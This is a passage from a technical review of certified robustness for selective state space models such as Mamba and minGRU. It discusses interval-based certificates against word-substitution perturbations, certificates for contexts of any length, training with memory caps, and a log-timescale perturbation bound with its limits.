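Thapliyal says only that clean accuracy stays flat or increases slightly as the penalty gets stronger. The radii are small. A radius of δ = 0.0001 is less than the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it, and δ = 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms.

A row sum of 0.999 is barely a contraction. The bound approaches 1,000 times δ‖B‖∞ in the long run and is already 62 times δ‖B‖∞ at the maximum of 64 words. With a row sum of 1.091, the bound at 64 words is about 2,900 times δ‖B‖∞. The penalty therefore helps mainly by stopping changes from growing rather than by making them fade. Its effect on longer comments is unclear, because Thapliyal reports both that the unpenalised classifier had no certificates at 32 words and that it certified 42 per cent at 64.

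The row-sum condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Thapliyal calls it both. The matrix [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]] is a counterexample to necessity. In the rotation example even the boxes diverge, but the true changes stay bounded. A linear classifier can be bounded without boxes. If C and D are the output matrices, the largest possible change in the score is exactly δ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of CB + D, CAB, CA²B and so on. Using this formula might certify more comments.

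### Certificates for contexts of any length

For selective layers, Xie and Alanwar place any number of copies of an extra text, such as a software licence, before the review. The attacker can replace words in the review and the extra text, and can alter each copy differently. Computing the certificate takes a fixed number of passes over one copy and one pass over the review, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of copies.

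A single state shows how this works. Let a_t lie in [0.79, 0.81] and u_t in [0.9, 1.1] at every step. Write the state's interval as a midpoint c and a half-width r. One step gives

new c = 0.8c + 1

new r = 0.81r + 0.01|c| + 0.1

These values settle at c = 5 and r = 0.15/0.19 ≈ 0.79, so the long-run interval is [4.21, 5.79]. Once the state is inside this interval, no permitted input can move it out. For a text of many words, the program combines the steps for one copy into a single map and solves for its fixed point. It then uses the resulting intervals as inputs to the next layer.

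The long-run interval does not cover short contexts, because the state starts at zero and is only about 1 after one step. Xie and Alanwar cover every number of copies, including none, by using a range that also contains the path from zero, which is [−0.79, 5.79] in this example. For networks trained without intervals, the long-run certificate held for 84 to 93.5 per cent of reviews at changes of 10⁻⁸, but the certificate for every number of copies held for at most 0.5 per cent.

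Another version covers every text made from a chosen set of words. It worked mainly for a single repeated word and certified no reviews for sets of 8 or 64 words, even with the training described next.

### Slow states hide from training

Interval training on short texts can lower the training loss without making the network robust on long ones. In Mamba and the minGRU (a simplified GRU whose gates do not depend on the old state), the input term shrinks as the factor a_t approaches 1. A state with a_t = 0.9999 covers only 5 per cent of the distance to its long-run value in 512 words, so the training loss includes little of the uncertainty that the state accumulates over a very long context. In a first set of experiments, interval-trained Mamba and minGRU-type networks lost their certificates for infinite contexts, mostly because of such states.

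Xie and Alanwar then put the certificate for every number of copies into the training loss and capped each state's memory at a time constant of 512 words. They trained three networks of each type on IMDB. The minGRU-type networks reached 83.7% clean accuracy on average and had certificates for every number of copies on 72.2% of reviews, 2.8 points fewer than for the reviews alone. Their clean accuracy was only slightly lower than with interval training on reviews alone.

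Mamba did less well with the same method. It kept 99% of its certificates when extra text was added, but two of the three networks fell below 78% clean accuracy. Ordinary interval training with a gentler schedule preserved 78.5% of the certificates for infinite contexts, so part of the original failure came from the training schedule.

The cap also limits how long the network can remember. With a time constant of 512 words, less than 0.04 per cent of a state remains after 4,096 words. Xie and Alanwar found no detectable trace of a review after that much neutral text. On a separate memory task, only a cap of twice the required memory span preserved both the certificates and nearly all of the memory. All these networks had just two layers of width 64.

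### Measuring the timescale on a log scale

Intervals still treat a_t and the input term as independent. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, use the link between them. They study one scalar state, which they call a cell, in a version of Mamba that discretises its differential equation exactly:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t)c_t, with c_t = B_t x_t/λ

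Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and c_t. If the starting state and every c_t lie between −M and M, so does every later state.

Bounding a_t and 1 − a_t with separate intervals loses this property. For λ = 1 and timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, the input weight 1 − a_t can be as large as 0.095, while the fraction of the old state that fades can be as small as 0.001. These extremes cannot occur in the same step, but combining them gives a limit of about 95M instead of M. Humphries and Midgley measured almost the same ratio in a trained network.

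Their theorem compares two runs from the same starting state. Suppose that at every step the timescales differ by at most a factor of e^ρ, the values of c_t differ by at most η, and the altered run's values stay between −M and M. Then for a sequence of any length

|h_t − h′_t| ≤ η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

With M = 1, η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.26.

The proof starts from the fact that multiplying Δ_t by e^ρ multiplies the input weight 1 − e^{−λΔ_t} by at most e^ρ, because this function is concave and starts at zero. The factor a_t therefore changes by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t), and the same limit holds when Δ_t falls. The difference between the two runs is

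a_t(h_{t−1} − h′_{t−1}) + (1 − a_t)(c_t − c′_t) + (a_t − a′_t)(h′_{t−1} − c′_t)

The last bracket is at most 2M in absolute value, so the new difference is at most a_t times the old one plus (1 − a_t) times the limit in the theorem. This bound is again a weighted average, so a difference that starts at zero never exceeds the limit. In a slow state, where a_t is close to 1, most of the old difference carries over at each step, but little new error is added.

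An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues limits the change in Δ_t to a fixed amount instead of a factor. The error added at each step then doesn't shrink with the input weight, and the bound grows in proportion to the input length unless Δ_t has a positive lower limit. Softplus has no positive lower limit in general, but its logarithm changes by at most as much as z does, so a limit on the change in z gives ρ.

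The theorem cannot be improved much when changes are small. Humphries and Midgley construct two runs in which c_t alternates between high and low values. One run gives more weight to the high values, and the other gives more weight to the low ones. The difference between the runs comes arbitrarily close to η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), which is 0.15 in the numerical example. A computer search found no larger difference.

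### From one cell to a trained block

To bound a whole Mamba block, Humphries and Midgley combine the theorem with Lipschitz constants for the other operations. They trained two small networks on one day of stock-market order data. One kept its timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used softplus. The table gives the largest change in the first block's output per unit change in its normalised input, according to each bound:

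| Timescale | Log-scale bound, any length | Fixed-amount bound, 5,000 steps | Fixed-amount bound with lower limit, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion | 216 million |
| softplus | 18.5 million | 359 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

For the restricted timescales, the fixed-amount bound is tighter for about the first eight steps. For softplus, it is looser at every length because the smallest guaranteed timescale was about 10⁻²¹.

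The log-scale bound is much better than the alternative but still too loose to be useful. For the restricted timescales, it allows an input change of one millionth to move the output by 9.3. The bounds for the two networks were between 300,000 and 3.2 million times larger than the output changes found by gradient attacks. Most of the gap comes from assuming the worst case over every possible input. For input changes of up to 0.0001, a local bound computed around a particular input was at most 12.7 times the change attacks found. The log scale made almost no difference to the local bound, because the actual timescale is known.

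Each certificate covers one block and starts after its normalisation layer, which rescales the input vector to a standard size. When the vector is nearly constant, this layer can greatly amplify small changes. In the network with restricted timescales, it amplified changes by a factor of up to 3.9 at the inputs that occurred, but by about 653 at a constant input. A certificate that held for every raw input would have to include at least the larger factor, and one for the whole network would also have to combine the blocks.

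The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, when inputs change by one millionth, rounding errors could exceed the certified change in about half of the cells of the network with restricted timescales. At lower precision, a_t can round to exactly 1, so the update is no longer a weighted average. The released Mamba code uses the input term Δ_t B_t x_t, so the theorem applies to it only with an upper limit on Δ_t and a larger constant. The theorem does not cover the newer Mamba-3, whose complex states rotate.
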